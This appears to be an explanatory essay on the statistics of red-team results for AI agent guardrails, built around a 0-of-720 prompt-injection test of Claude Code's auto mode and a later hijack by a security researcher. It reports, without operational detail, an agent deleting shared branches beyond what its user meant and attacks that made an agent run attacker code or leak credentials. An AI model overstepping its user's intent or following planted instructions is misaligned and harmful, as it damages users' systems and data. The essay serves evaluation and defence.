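# What small red-team success counts can and cannot establish about agent guardrails

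## What a claim to have blocked every attack rests on

Companies that build AI agents test the safeguards around them by attacking them. They usually publish how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded, and the second number is often zero. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer). Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for programming. A user describes a bug, and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the program and tries again, sometimes for hours with nobody watching.

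An agent that can act can do damage even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused side versions of a code base. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Attackers add to the risk in two ways. In a prompt injection, they plant instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, a user asks an agent to sort their inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the bank statements to an outside address. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid, for instance by repeatedly rewording a refused request as fiction. A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system with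 permission in order to find such weaknesses before anyone else does. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Anthropic in a two-week pilot, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which attacks Claude Code's safeguards missed.

### Kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop an agent from taking harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, sorts guardrails by where they apply.

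Some guardrails apply to the model. A developer can train it to ignore instructions in an email, or add a filter, often a second, smaller model, that checks what the agent reads or is about to do. Others restrict the environment. The agent can work in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and if the user's passwords are kept out of it, a hijacked agent can't leak them. A third group limits the outside tools and data the agent can use. For example, an administrator can let it read a company database but not write to it.

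The oldest guardrail in Claude Code required the user's approval before each risky action. Users approved about 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them.

A working sandbox stops a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. Training and filters only make the action less likely, and Anthropic concedes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". Developers therefore layer several guardrails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth and notes that success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025.

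### What the number depends on

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried, under a stated rule for what counts as success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how patients in general would fare. What it estimates depends on a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of the goals attackers might pursue, and the conditions under which they work, including their resources and knowledge of the system. Changing any of these can change the rate for the same guardrail.

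Auto mode, a guardrail in Claude Code that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user, shows how much the number can change. The first two rows below come from Anthropic's March description of the system, and the other three come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

| What auto mode faced | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted | 17% |
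| 1,000 generated attempts to send data to an outsider | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after a round of fixes | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 11% |
| 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten runs each | 0% |

Anthropic revised auto mode between March and August, so some of the spread comes from changes in the product. More of it probably comes from differences in how the testers ran the tests. In the first four rows, they gave a harmful action directly to the classifier, the model inside auto mode that judges actions, and recorded whether it flagged the action. In the last row, the classifier had a harmful action to judge only if a planted text first led the agent to attempt one. The zero therefore reflects both the agent's own resistance and the guardrail, and the agents resisted nearly all of the same attacks with auto mode switched off.

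How attackers develop their attacks matters as much as what the attacks target. Testers may fix a set of attacks in advance or revise each one in response to the guardrail. They may also develop an attack on one system and try it on another, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a transfer attack, as opposed to a direct one. Transfer attacks may rarely succeed against a guardrail even if direct attacks succeed much more often.

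A judge must also decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the output for a telltale phrase, or another AI model. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge's verdict can differ from the criterion it stands in for, either because the judge misapplies a good rule or because the rule itself is bad. Their example of a bad rule is one that marks any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, which a judge can apply perfectly without measuring safety.

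A claim to have blocked every attack also depends on the attack budget, which is the attempts, time, money, skill and access that the attackers had. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 when attackers had one attempt. When they had 100 attempts and adapted their attacks along the way, the figure was 5% to 6%, at least fifty times as high. Both figures come from Anthropic. The single-attempt figure alone is a poor guide to how the model fares against a persistent attacker.

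Finally, the claim depends on what counts as one attack. It can be a single run, a scenario that the testers repeat several times, or a whole campaign by one attacker. Suppose that an attack works one time in ten and the testers run it ten times. The expected success rate per run is 10%. But if the testers count the whole scenario as one attack, which succeeds if any of its runs does, the chance of success is about 65%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. When no run succeeds, the count is zero either way, so it is easy to forget that N, the number of attacks, could be 72 scenarios or 720 runs.

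### The test of auto mode

Auto mode has two layers. A probe scans what the agent reads, including web pages, files and command output, and attaches a warning if the content resembles an attempt to take over the agent. The classifier examines the more consequential actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the material the agent has read, so text planted on a web page cannot directly influence it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

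On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It based its case partly on an evaluation it had commissioned from an outside tester, Trajectory Labs. The tester used 72 scenarios, each with a task for the agent, a goal for the attacker and an entry point for the attack. All the attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which hostile instructions arrive through content rather than from the user. The tester ran each scenario ten times against each of three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded.

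A strength of the design is that Anthropic never had access to the scenarios, so it could not have adjusted auto mode to pass them, deliberately or by accident. A developer learns very little from testing a filter on the same attacks it used to build the filter.

The way the attacks were developed also limits what the zero covers. Their final versions were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. Anthropic presents this as fair because the attacks were new to every model in the evaluation. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it also makes every attack in the set a transfer attack, in the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues. Nobody in this test revised an attack after seeing it fail against Opus 5 with auto mode on.

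The tester, Trajectory Labs, also built its own browser integration and used it for both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's competing agent. Anthropic reported a higher rate of successful attacks against Codex than against Claude Code. The tests therefore did not cover the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic says that readers should take the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard in a given deployment. Real users could face more or less risk than the results suggest. The official extension may give them extra protection, but they may also expose the agent to files, packages and connected services that the scenarios did not include.

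The count of 720 is also specific to the version tested, Claude Code 2.1.205, which was publicly available in mid-July. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, auto mode became the built-in starting mode only with version 2.1.228, so everyone who received auto mode by default was running a later version than the one tested. Later versions may well be safer, but the test did not cover them.

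Finally, the rule for success was demanding. An attack counted only if, outside the test environment, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as theft of sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing. This rule is sensible for measuring serious harm, but an attack that diverted the agent into something reversible would count as a failed attack. "No attack succeeded" therefore does not mean that no planted text ever influenced an agent.

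People close to the product described its defences in broader terms. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu, who said in July, before the publication, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked afterwards that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Willison found the comparison with human reviewers convincing. In the study behind the table's fourth row, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation on prompt injection, and he described a type of attack that he did not see how any version of auto mode could stop.

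### A targeted attack nineteen days later

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. When the attack succeeded, the agent ran code of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes, for a total of ten in fifteen runs.

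Rehberger called these numbers "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". He was right to be cautious, because fifteen runs of a few closely related attacks measure how reliably a finished attack works, not how many other equally powerful attacks exist or how often an ordinary user would meet one.

Rehberger also reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed and closed the report as "Informative". In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That wording is his, but it agrees with what Anthropic has published. The company wrote in its August announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and it warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

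Rehberger nevertheless thought the company sent a mixed message by advertising a 0.00% success rate and then placing a working attack outside the product's scope. Crosley is more forgiving. He considers the reply to Rehberger the honest account of what a classifier can do, but faults the company for marketing the test result as a property of the product. Crosley's reading seems better, because the announcement's sentence about the 720 attempts was accurate and the trouble began when people treated it as a description of auto mode in general.

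In a second post, Willison (2026) initially discussed Rehberger's finding as a challenge to Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but three days later he accepted a reader's objection that it did not fit the classic definition of prompt injection. The label makes no difference to a user whose machine is running a stranger's code, but it matters a great deal for the count. Testers collecting prompt injections would have had no reason to include this attack, and Anthropic could have repeated the Trajectory Labs test a hundred times without encountering it.

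### Three claims that one zero seems to support

The statements "none of 720 attempts succeeded" and "ten of fifteen attempts succeeded" are compatible because they concern different attacks. Readers tend to see a conflict because they mistake the first statement for one of two stronger claims.

The weakest claim is that these attacks failed. It covers only the 72 scenarios, the version of Claude Code that ran them and the judge that scored them. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of claim descriptive. If the testers kept honest records and the judge scored the attacks correctly, the claim is true, and no later attack by Rehberger or anyone else can make it false.

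A stronger claim is that attacks like these rarely succeed. This claim generalizes from the attacks in the test to a larger population from which they might have come. It requires a reason to think that the 72 scenarios resemble that population, and enough scenarios to support the generalization. Similarly, doctors care about the results of the drug trial mainly for what they imply about other patients, and that implication fails if the trial enrolled only the young and healthy.

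The strongest claim is that no attacker will succeed. The parallel with medicine does not hold for this claim, because an attacker, unlike a disease, searches for cases where the guardrail will fail and can keep using any attack that works.

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds in one run against a particular version of the agent, and let $D$ be the distribution the testers draw attacks from. The second claim is that the average of $p(a)$ over $D$ is small. The third is that the maximum of $p(a)$ over every attack an adversary could find and carry out is close to zero. The second claim does not imply the third, because the average can be tiny even when the maximum is near one.

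Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand attacks in $D$ is as good as Rehberger's and works two times in three, while the others never work. The average success rate is then about one in 1,500. Testers who draw 72 attacks at random have about a 93% chance of drawing none that work ($0.999^{72} \approx 0.93$). In that case they will report zero successes, and they will be right that attacks drawn from $D$ rarely succeed. But an attacker who has found one of the working attacks will still get through on two attempts out of three.

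Like Rehberger, Anthropic has reported a high success rate for a single well-chosen attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Over 25 repetitions of that prompt, the agent sent out the user's credentials 24 times. The exercise came before the tests of auto mode and used a different route of attack, so this result does not estimate auto mode's failure rate. But it shows how far the success rate of one attack can be from the average over many.

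Rehberger's result therefore does not affect the first claim, but it refutes the third for Opus 5 in auto mode as it stood in late August, since one reliable attack is enough to do so. Crosley notes that a release on 1 September ended automatic approval for several categories of action, though Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that this would have stopped the attack. Even if it would have, that would not establish the third claim, because blocking one attack is not evidence that no others would work.

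The test supports the second claim, but how strongly depends on what "like these" means. If the population is indirect prompt injections that someone developed against an earlier Claude model and then reused, the Trajectory Labs test is direct evidence that they rarely work. If it is everything a capable person might try against the current version, the test sampled only a small part of it. Even for the narrower population, "rarely" needs a number, and zero successes can only give an upper bound on the underlying success rate. That bound depends on how many independent trials the testers ran.

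## Working out what zero successes in N trials rules out

Suppose each attack in a test succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each attack then fails with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 1%, a hundred attacks will all fail about 37% of the time, so zero successes is poor evidence that the rate is below 1%. If $p$ is 10%, a hundred attacks will all fail about three times in 100,000, so zero successes practically rules out that rate.

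Somewhere between 1% and 10% is a rate at which a clean result would be just surprising enough to count against it. Statisticians usually set "surprising enough" at 5%, which gives an equation with one unknown:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

The solution is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest success rate still compatible with the data at that level of confidence. For 100 trials with no successes, it is 3.0%. For the 720 attempts against each model in auto mode, it is 0.42%, or about one in 240, if all 720 are independent.

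A shortcut gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the equation into $N \ln(1-p) = -2.996$, and when $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$. The bound is therefore about $3/N$, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats typical uses from the older literature, such as a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial with no major side effects, and an airline that has never had a fatality.

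| Clean trials | One-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.51% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

An attack that fails in all ten trials could still work one time in four. Lowering the upper bound on its success rate to a tenth of its value takes roughly ten times as many trials.

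The last column differs because a two-sided interval splits its 5% allowance for error between its two ends. *Detecting a single event*, a teaching note by the statistician Martin Bland, tabulates such limits by finding the rate at which the probability of zero successes is 2.5% rather than 5%. With zero successes, the lower end is always zero and the true rate cannot fall below it, so the two-sided interval is equivalent to a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. The one-sided bound is the more direct test of a claim that a rate is low, but either is acceptable if the testers state which one they used. Otherwise, a reader who compares one company's 3.0% with another's 3.6% may see a difference between two identical results.

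The "95%" describes the method rather than this particular guardrail. Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that 95% of the bounds testers might compute this way would lie above the true rate. Saying that this guardrail's rate has a 95% probability of lying below 0.42% also requires some view of which rates were plausible before the test.

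### What has to be true of the trials

The formula assumes independent trials. Ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be fully independent, so 0.42% is the most favourable reading of the auto mode result.

The bound also assumes a single success rate throughout the test, though a mixture of strong and weak attacks doesn't invalidate it. If the testers draw each attack at random from a distribution $D$, every trial succeeds with the average probability over $D$, and the bound applies to that average. If they use a fixed list of unequal attacks, the chance that all of them fail is never greater than it would be if each had the average success rate, so the bound on the average still holds. The assumption fails if the developer updates the product halfway through, or if the attackers change tactics after each failure.

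The most important assumption for anyone using the number is that the attacks are a fair sample of the population in the claim. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a paper on software that converts plain English into an engineering modelling language, provides a good model for the wording. All 604 test cases ended without errors, and the paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for cases "drawn from this evaluated four-backend mixture". It disclaims any guarantee for arbitrary inputs. A red team could use nearly the same sentence, replacing the mixture with its own attack set.

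### Small counts that are not zero

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code often worked, so it needs a different calculation. By Crosley's account, the primary version was among those that succeeded in three of five runs. The observed success rate is 60%, but with only five runs, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, which extends the reasoning behind the zero-count bound to any count. For three successes in five, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. That gives an interval of about 15% to 95%. For the variant that succeeded four times in five, the interval is about 28% to 99%, so the runs can't show whether that variant was better than the others. They do show that the primary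 attack, in the conditions Rehberger used, worked far more often than once in 240 attempts.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying programs trained by trial and error, uses a formula for the upper end alone. After $k$ failures in $N$ episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution (a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1) with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$, which any spreadsheet can compute. With $k=0$, this reduces to the formula above. One successful attack in 720 independent trials gives a bound of 0.66%, and two give 0.87%.

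Many people would instead reach for the formula in introductory textbooks:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For three successes in five it gives an interval from 17% to 103%. For zero in 720 the term under the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had settled the matter.

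*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) documents both faults and a less visible one: the intervals contain the true rate less often than they should. In simulated tests of language models with known true rates and 100 data points, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the formula does much worse near the ends. If the true rate is 1%, which is about where a good guardrail should be, 37% of tests with 100 trials have no successes, and each of those gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The formula's intervals can therefore contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

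Bowyer and colleagues find Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian one. For three successes in five trials, the Wilson interval is 23% to 88%. The choice hardly matters for a clean result: after 100 trials with no successes, the two-sided upper limits are 3.7% for Wilson and 3.6% for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson still has an advantage for safety claims, because its intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, while Wilson intervals contain it only about 95% of the time.

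### Why one success can outweigh any number of failures

The bound $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$ shrinks as $N$ grows but never reaches zero, so failed attacks, however many, cannot prove that every attack will fail. One repeatable success, such as Rehberger's, is enough to show that some attack works.

The same lesson applies in surgery. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 note in the *BMJ*, responded to a boom in keyhole surgery, when surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. It reminded them that a complication missing from a series may still happen to a later patient.

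The exact interval has the same asymmetry. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper-Pearson to the chance that a model produces harmful text, and notes that the lower bound is a "trivial" zero when no harmful output turns up. A test with no successes is therefore consistent with a rate of zero and with any rate below the upper bound. With three successes in five trials, the lower bound rises to 15%.

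A single success may be a scoring mistake or an accident in the test environment, but that explanation becomes hard to defend once someone has reproduced the attack.

The asymmetry holds only for the absolute claim that no attacks succeed, though. If the claim is that attacks from a certain population rarely succeed, one success in 720 trials raises the upper bound on their success rate from 0.42% to 0.66%, which few people would call a refutation. A developer who had claimed that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed could still claim it.

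### Bringing in what was known before the test

A confidence bound uses only the test results, but testers usually know more. They may have seen how similar guardrails or earlier versions of the same one held up. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the data. It starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each possible success rate, then reweights each rate in proportion to how well it predicts the observed result.

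The convenient prior for success counts is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. It carries the same weight as having seen $a$ successful attacks in $a+b$ trials. After $N$ further trials without a success, the parameters become $a$ and $b+N$, and the posterior mean of the success rate is $a/(a+b+N)$.

A tester who has seen guardrails of this type let through about 2% of such attacks might give that experience the weight of 50 trials, so her prior has $a=1$ and $b=49$. After 100 clean trials, her average estimate is 0.67%, and she can say with 95% probability that the rate is below 2.0%. A colleague who once saw a similar guardrail fail one time in five might give that memory the weight of ten trials ($a=2$, $b=8$). After the same 100 trials, his average estimate is 1.8% and his 95% limit is 4.3%. The classical bound of 3.0% lies between these two limits.

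To avoid such disagreements, analysts often choose a prior meant to express ignorance. The most familiar is the uniform prior ($a=b=1$), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It gives a limit of about $3/(N+1)$, almost identical to the rule of three. Littlewood and Wright prove that, with this prior, the numbers of trials the Bayesian and classical methods require always differ by exactly one.

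Several priors can express ignorance about the success rate, and they disagree most when the count is zero. Zero successes rule out high rates, but the conclusion about low rates depends on how much weight the prior placed close to zero, which the data can't correct. Winkler and colleagues vary the prior from uniform to the extreme case $a=b=0$, and after ten trials without a success, the 95% upper limit ranges from 23.8% to practically zero. After 720 such trials, the uniform prior gives a limit of 0.41%, while the Jeffreys prior ($a=b=0.5$), another common choice, gives about 0.27%.

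Their remedy is to include prior knowledge in the estimate. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. A doctor who had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would now have a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

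Bowyer and colleagues defend the uniform prior because they think error bars should come from the test, not from someone's expectations, which are often hard to justify. They are probably right for published claims about guardrails. In the contrast-agent example, the prior accounts for most of the sixteen-fold drop from 1.8% to 0.11%, and a developer choosing a prior for its own product has an obvious incentive to pick one that makes the product look safer. The argument of Winkler and colleagues is stronger for a private decision, where a poorly chosen prior would mislead only the person who chose it.

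They also warn against using a cautious upper bound in later calculations. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at just under 2%. Their average estimate of that rate, which drew on medical experts as well as the data, put her chance at 5.3%, so the cautious bound would have understated her risk.

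With guardrails, the more likely mistake is adding bounds together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when several probabilities are combined. Suppose testers attack an agent through email, web pages and files, with 100 clean trials for each. Adding the three bounds gives about 9%. But if the three rates added up to 9%, 300 clean trials would be extremely unlikely, and a joint calculation limits their sum to about 3%.

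A Bayesian calculation can also give the probability of future results, which a confidence bound alone cannot. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next $m$ trials will all be clean after $N$ clean ones is $(N+1)/(N+m+1)$. After 720 clean trials, the chance of another 720 clean trials is only about 50%.

### How far a clean result should shift opinion

Bandana Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours one specified rate over another. Call the worrying rate $p_u$ and the acceptable rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

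$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^N.$$

The odds in favour of the worrying rate after the test are the prior odds multiplied by this number. The closer the number is to 1, the less the test changes those odds.

Kaur considers 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, zero successes give a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which cuts the odds of the worrying rate by a factor of 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds barely change. With 720 independent trials, the odds fall by a factor of 38 for the first pair of rates and only 1.4 for the second. Zero successes in this many trials are therefore strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

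The chance that a flawed system passes shows the same dependence. Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a system whose true rate is the one the test was supposed to exclude. Keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes 299 trials if the true rate is 1%, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05, and 2,995 trials if it is 0.1%. A guardrail that lets through one attack in a thousand would block every attack in 720 independent trials about 49% of the time.

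When Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 trials, zero failures and one failure of the safeguards are both evidence for the lower rate. A system with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so even a single failure favors 0.5%, as Kaur acknowledges later. Kaur's result that zero failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure is therefore less of a challenge than it first appears to the usual view that one failure counts for more than many passes. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, zero failures favors the lower rate and one failure favors the higher, and the single failure is the stronger evidence.

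This reasoning doesn't apply to the question of whether a system can fail at all. For that question, Kaur's analysis gives a reproduced failure a likelihood ratio of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the procedure falsely reports a failure. If that chance is 1%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a system with a very rare weakness would almost certainly have passed too.

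Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, which has a commercial interest in what buyers believe about testing. The affiliation matters little here because the mathematics is easy to verify. Kaur calls it elementary and traces it to a 1983 medical paper, and anyone can check $0.99^{299}$ on a phone. The harm rates in the examples are less certain, since Kaur assumes them from sparse published estimates. The formula can show what a test of a given size would detect, but not whether real guardrails fail once in a hundred attacks or once in ten thousand.

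### Choosing N before the test

All of this is more useful before a test than after it. The testers first choose the rate they want to exclude, and then solve the original equation for $N$:

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05. A plan can also allow for one successful attack, at the price of a longer test.

| Rate to exclude | Trials at 95%, no successes | Trials at 99%, no successes | Trials at 95%, one success allowed |
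|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

These figures are for bounding the rate of one guardrail. Showing that one guardrail is better than another usually takes many more trials.

The right rate to exclude depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Kaur's rule is that the likelihood ratio should be no larger than one divided by the product of the prior odds and the ratio of the two possible losses. Someone who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate to that standard takes 915 trials without a successful attack, about three times the 299 in the table.

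The testers must also decide in advance when to stop and what to do if an attack succeeds. Littlewood and Wright met this problem in a discussion about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software failed in fewer than one emergency in a thousand, which takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would fix the fault, and one proposal was that the fixed version should then pass the same test from the beginning.

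This rule is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright observe that if testers keep repeating the test, any system will eventually pass it, even if nobody fixes anything. A guardrail that lets through 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of blocking all 299 attacks in a series. If its developer runs ten such series and publishes the best one, the chance that the published series has no failures is about 40%.

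Their alternative still counts the failure after the fix. Starting from a uniform prior, a failure in the 1,000th simulated emergency would mean running another 5,635 without a failure, more than the original test required. The second test would be shorter than the first only if the first failure came after the 2,033rd emergency. The two authors concede that the rule can still be too lenient, because it doesn't account for the possibility that a fix introduces a worse fault.

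Some teams prefer to watch the results come in and stop when they have seen enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, points out that an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this. The paper uses a confidence sequence instead, a series of intervals that are all valid at once, so testers can stop whenever they like. For rare events, the upper limit can be much looser. At 95% confidence, the paper's simplest version gives a limit of about 11% after 720 trials with no successes, compared with 0.42% for a test whose length the testers fixed beforehand. Tighter sequences exist, but a red team doesn't need one if it can commit to a number of trials in advance and will publish the result however it turns out.

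## Counting the independent trials

Every bound so far depends on N, which in the auto mode test could be 720 runs or 72 scenarios. Counting runs gives the 95% bound of 0.42%, and counting scenarios gives 4.1%. Which bound is closer to the truth depends on how much the repeated runs had in common. If an attack has already failed nine times in a scenario, it will probably fail the tenth time too, so the testers learn less from the tenth run than from one run of a new scenario.

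### What to count

The unit counted as a trial should match the claim. Someone who wants to know how reliably a finished attack works should count runs, as Rehberger did. A claim about attacks of a certain kind requires counting scenarios, or techniques if many scenarios reuse the same one. A claim about what skilled people can do to a guardrail requires counting people or campaigns, where a campaign is everything one attacker tries between a fresh start and giving up.

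These counts can differ greatly. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence that shows outside text to the agent as an image, seven expert red teamers spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 injections, of which 386 worked against at least one model. If none had worked, the bound would be 0.10% with each injection counted as an independent trial, but 35% with each expert counted as one. The 35% is an upper bound on the share of similar experts who would get through in the same time, which is usually closer to what a buyer wants to know.

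The seven experts could see the agent's replies and tool calls and use them to adjust their next attempt. Kaur argues that an expert who issues a hundred probes, basing each on the result of the last, has run only one trial, because the chance of success changes as the expert learns and all the probes share the same person's skills and blind spots. If the expert has never heard of the technique that would work, a hundred probes may miss it just as one would. A second trial begins when a different person, or the same program with a new random seed, starts with nothing carried over. Kaur thinks counting probes as trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse these formulas in their own favour.

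One campaign can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break a bad guardrail 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the guardrail is bad fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to reduce the odds as much, if the task were to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, so a red team has to measure its own before it can use this argument.

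The success count also depends on the rule for combining runs. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of 90 prompt-injection cases, counts a case as broken for a model if at least one attack on that model succeeds. Against one defence, the attacks broke an average of 48.8 cases per model, or 54%. Counting a case as broken if any of the five models fails raises the result from the same runs to 74 cases, or 82%.

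### Repeated runs of one scenario

Survey researchers get correlated answers when, for instance, they interview several people in one household. Their standard correction is the design effect, $1+(m-1)r$. Applied to red-team runs, $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $r$ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide about as much information.

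If every scenario has the same chance of success, $r$ is 0, because knowing which scenario a run belongs to doesn't help predict its result. If the attack in each scenario either always works or never works, $r$ is 1 and repeating it adds no information. For the auto mode test, $m$ is 10, so at $r=0.5$ the design effect is 5.5 and the 720 runs give about as much information as 131 independent runs.

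| Correlation between runs | Effective trials | Bound from effective trials | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The auto mode results can't show which row applies, because 720 identical outcomes contain no information about correlation. Anthropic reports that 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against Codex, which is 42 of 720, but published no breakdown by scenario. A breakdown could have given a hint, because the runs would look independent if 42 different scenarios had one success each, while $r$ would be close to 1 if four attacks worked every time and a fifth worked twice. Even then, the correlation for Claude Code might be different. Rehberger's attack worked in some runs and not in others, which suggests a value below 1, but three variants of one attack are weak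 evidence.

The last two columns differ because the effective sample size is only an approximation. Kaur warns against using it in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials. A deeper problem is that the design effect describes how much the average success rate would vary from one test to another, whereas the bound after a clean test depends on the probability of seeing no successes. Two sets of scenarios can have the same variation but different probabilities of no successes.

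A beta-binomial model calculates the probability directly. It assumes that each scenario has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and that runs of the same scenario share that rate. If $\mu$ is the average rate and $s=(1-r)/r$, the chance that all $m$ runs of one scenario fail is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{s\mu}{s+j}\right).$$

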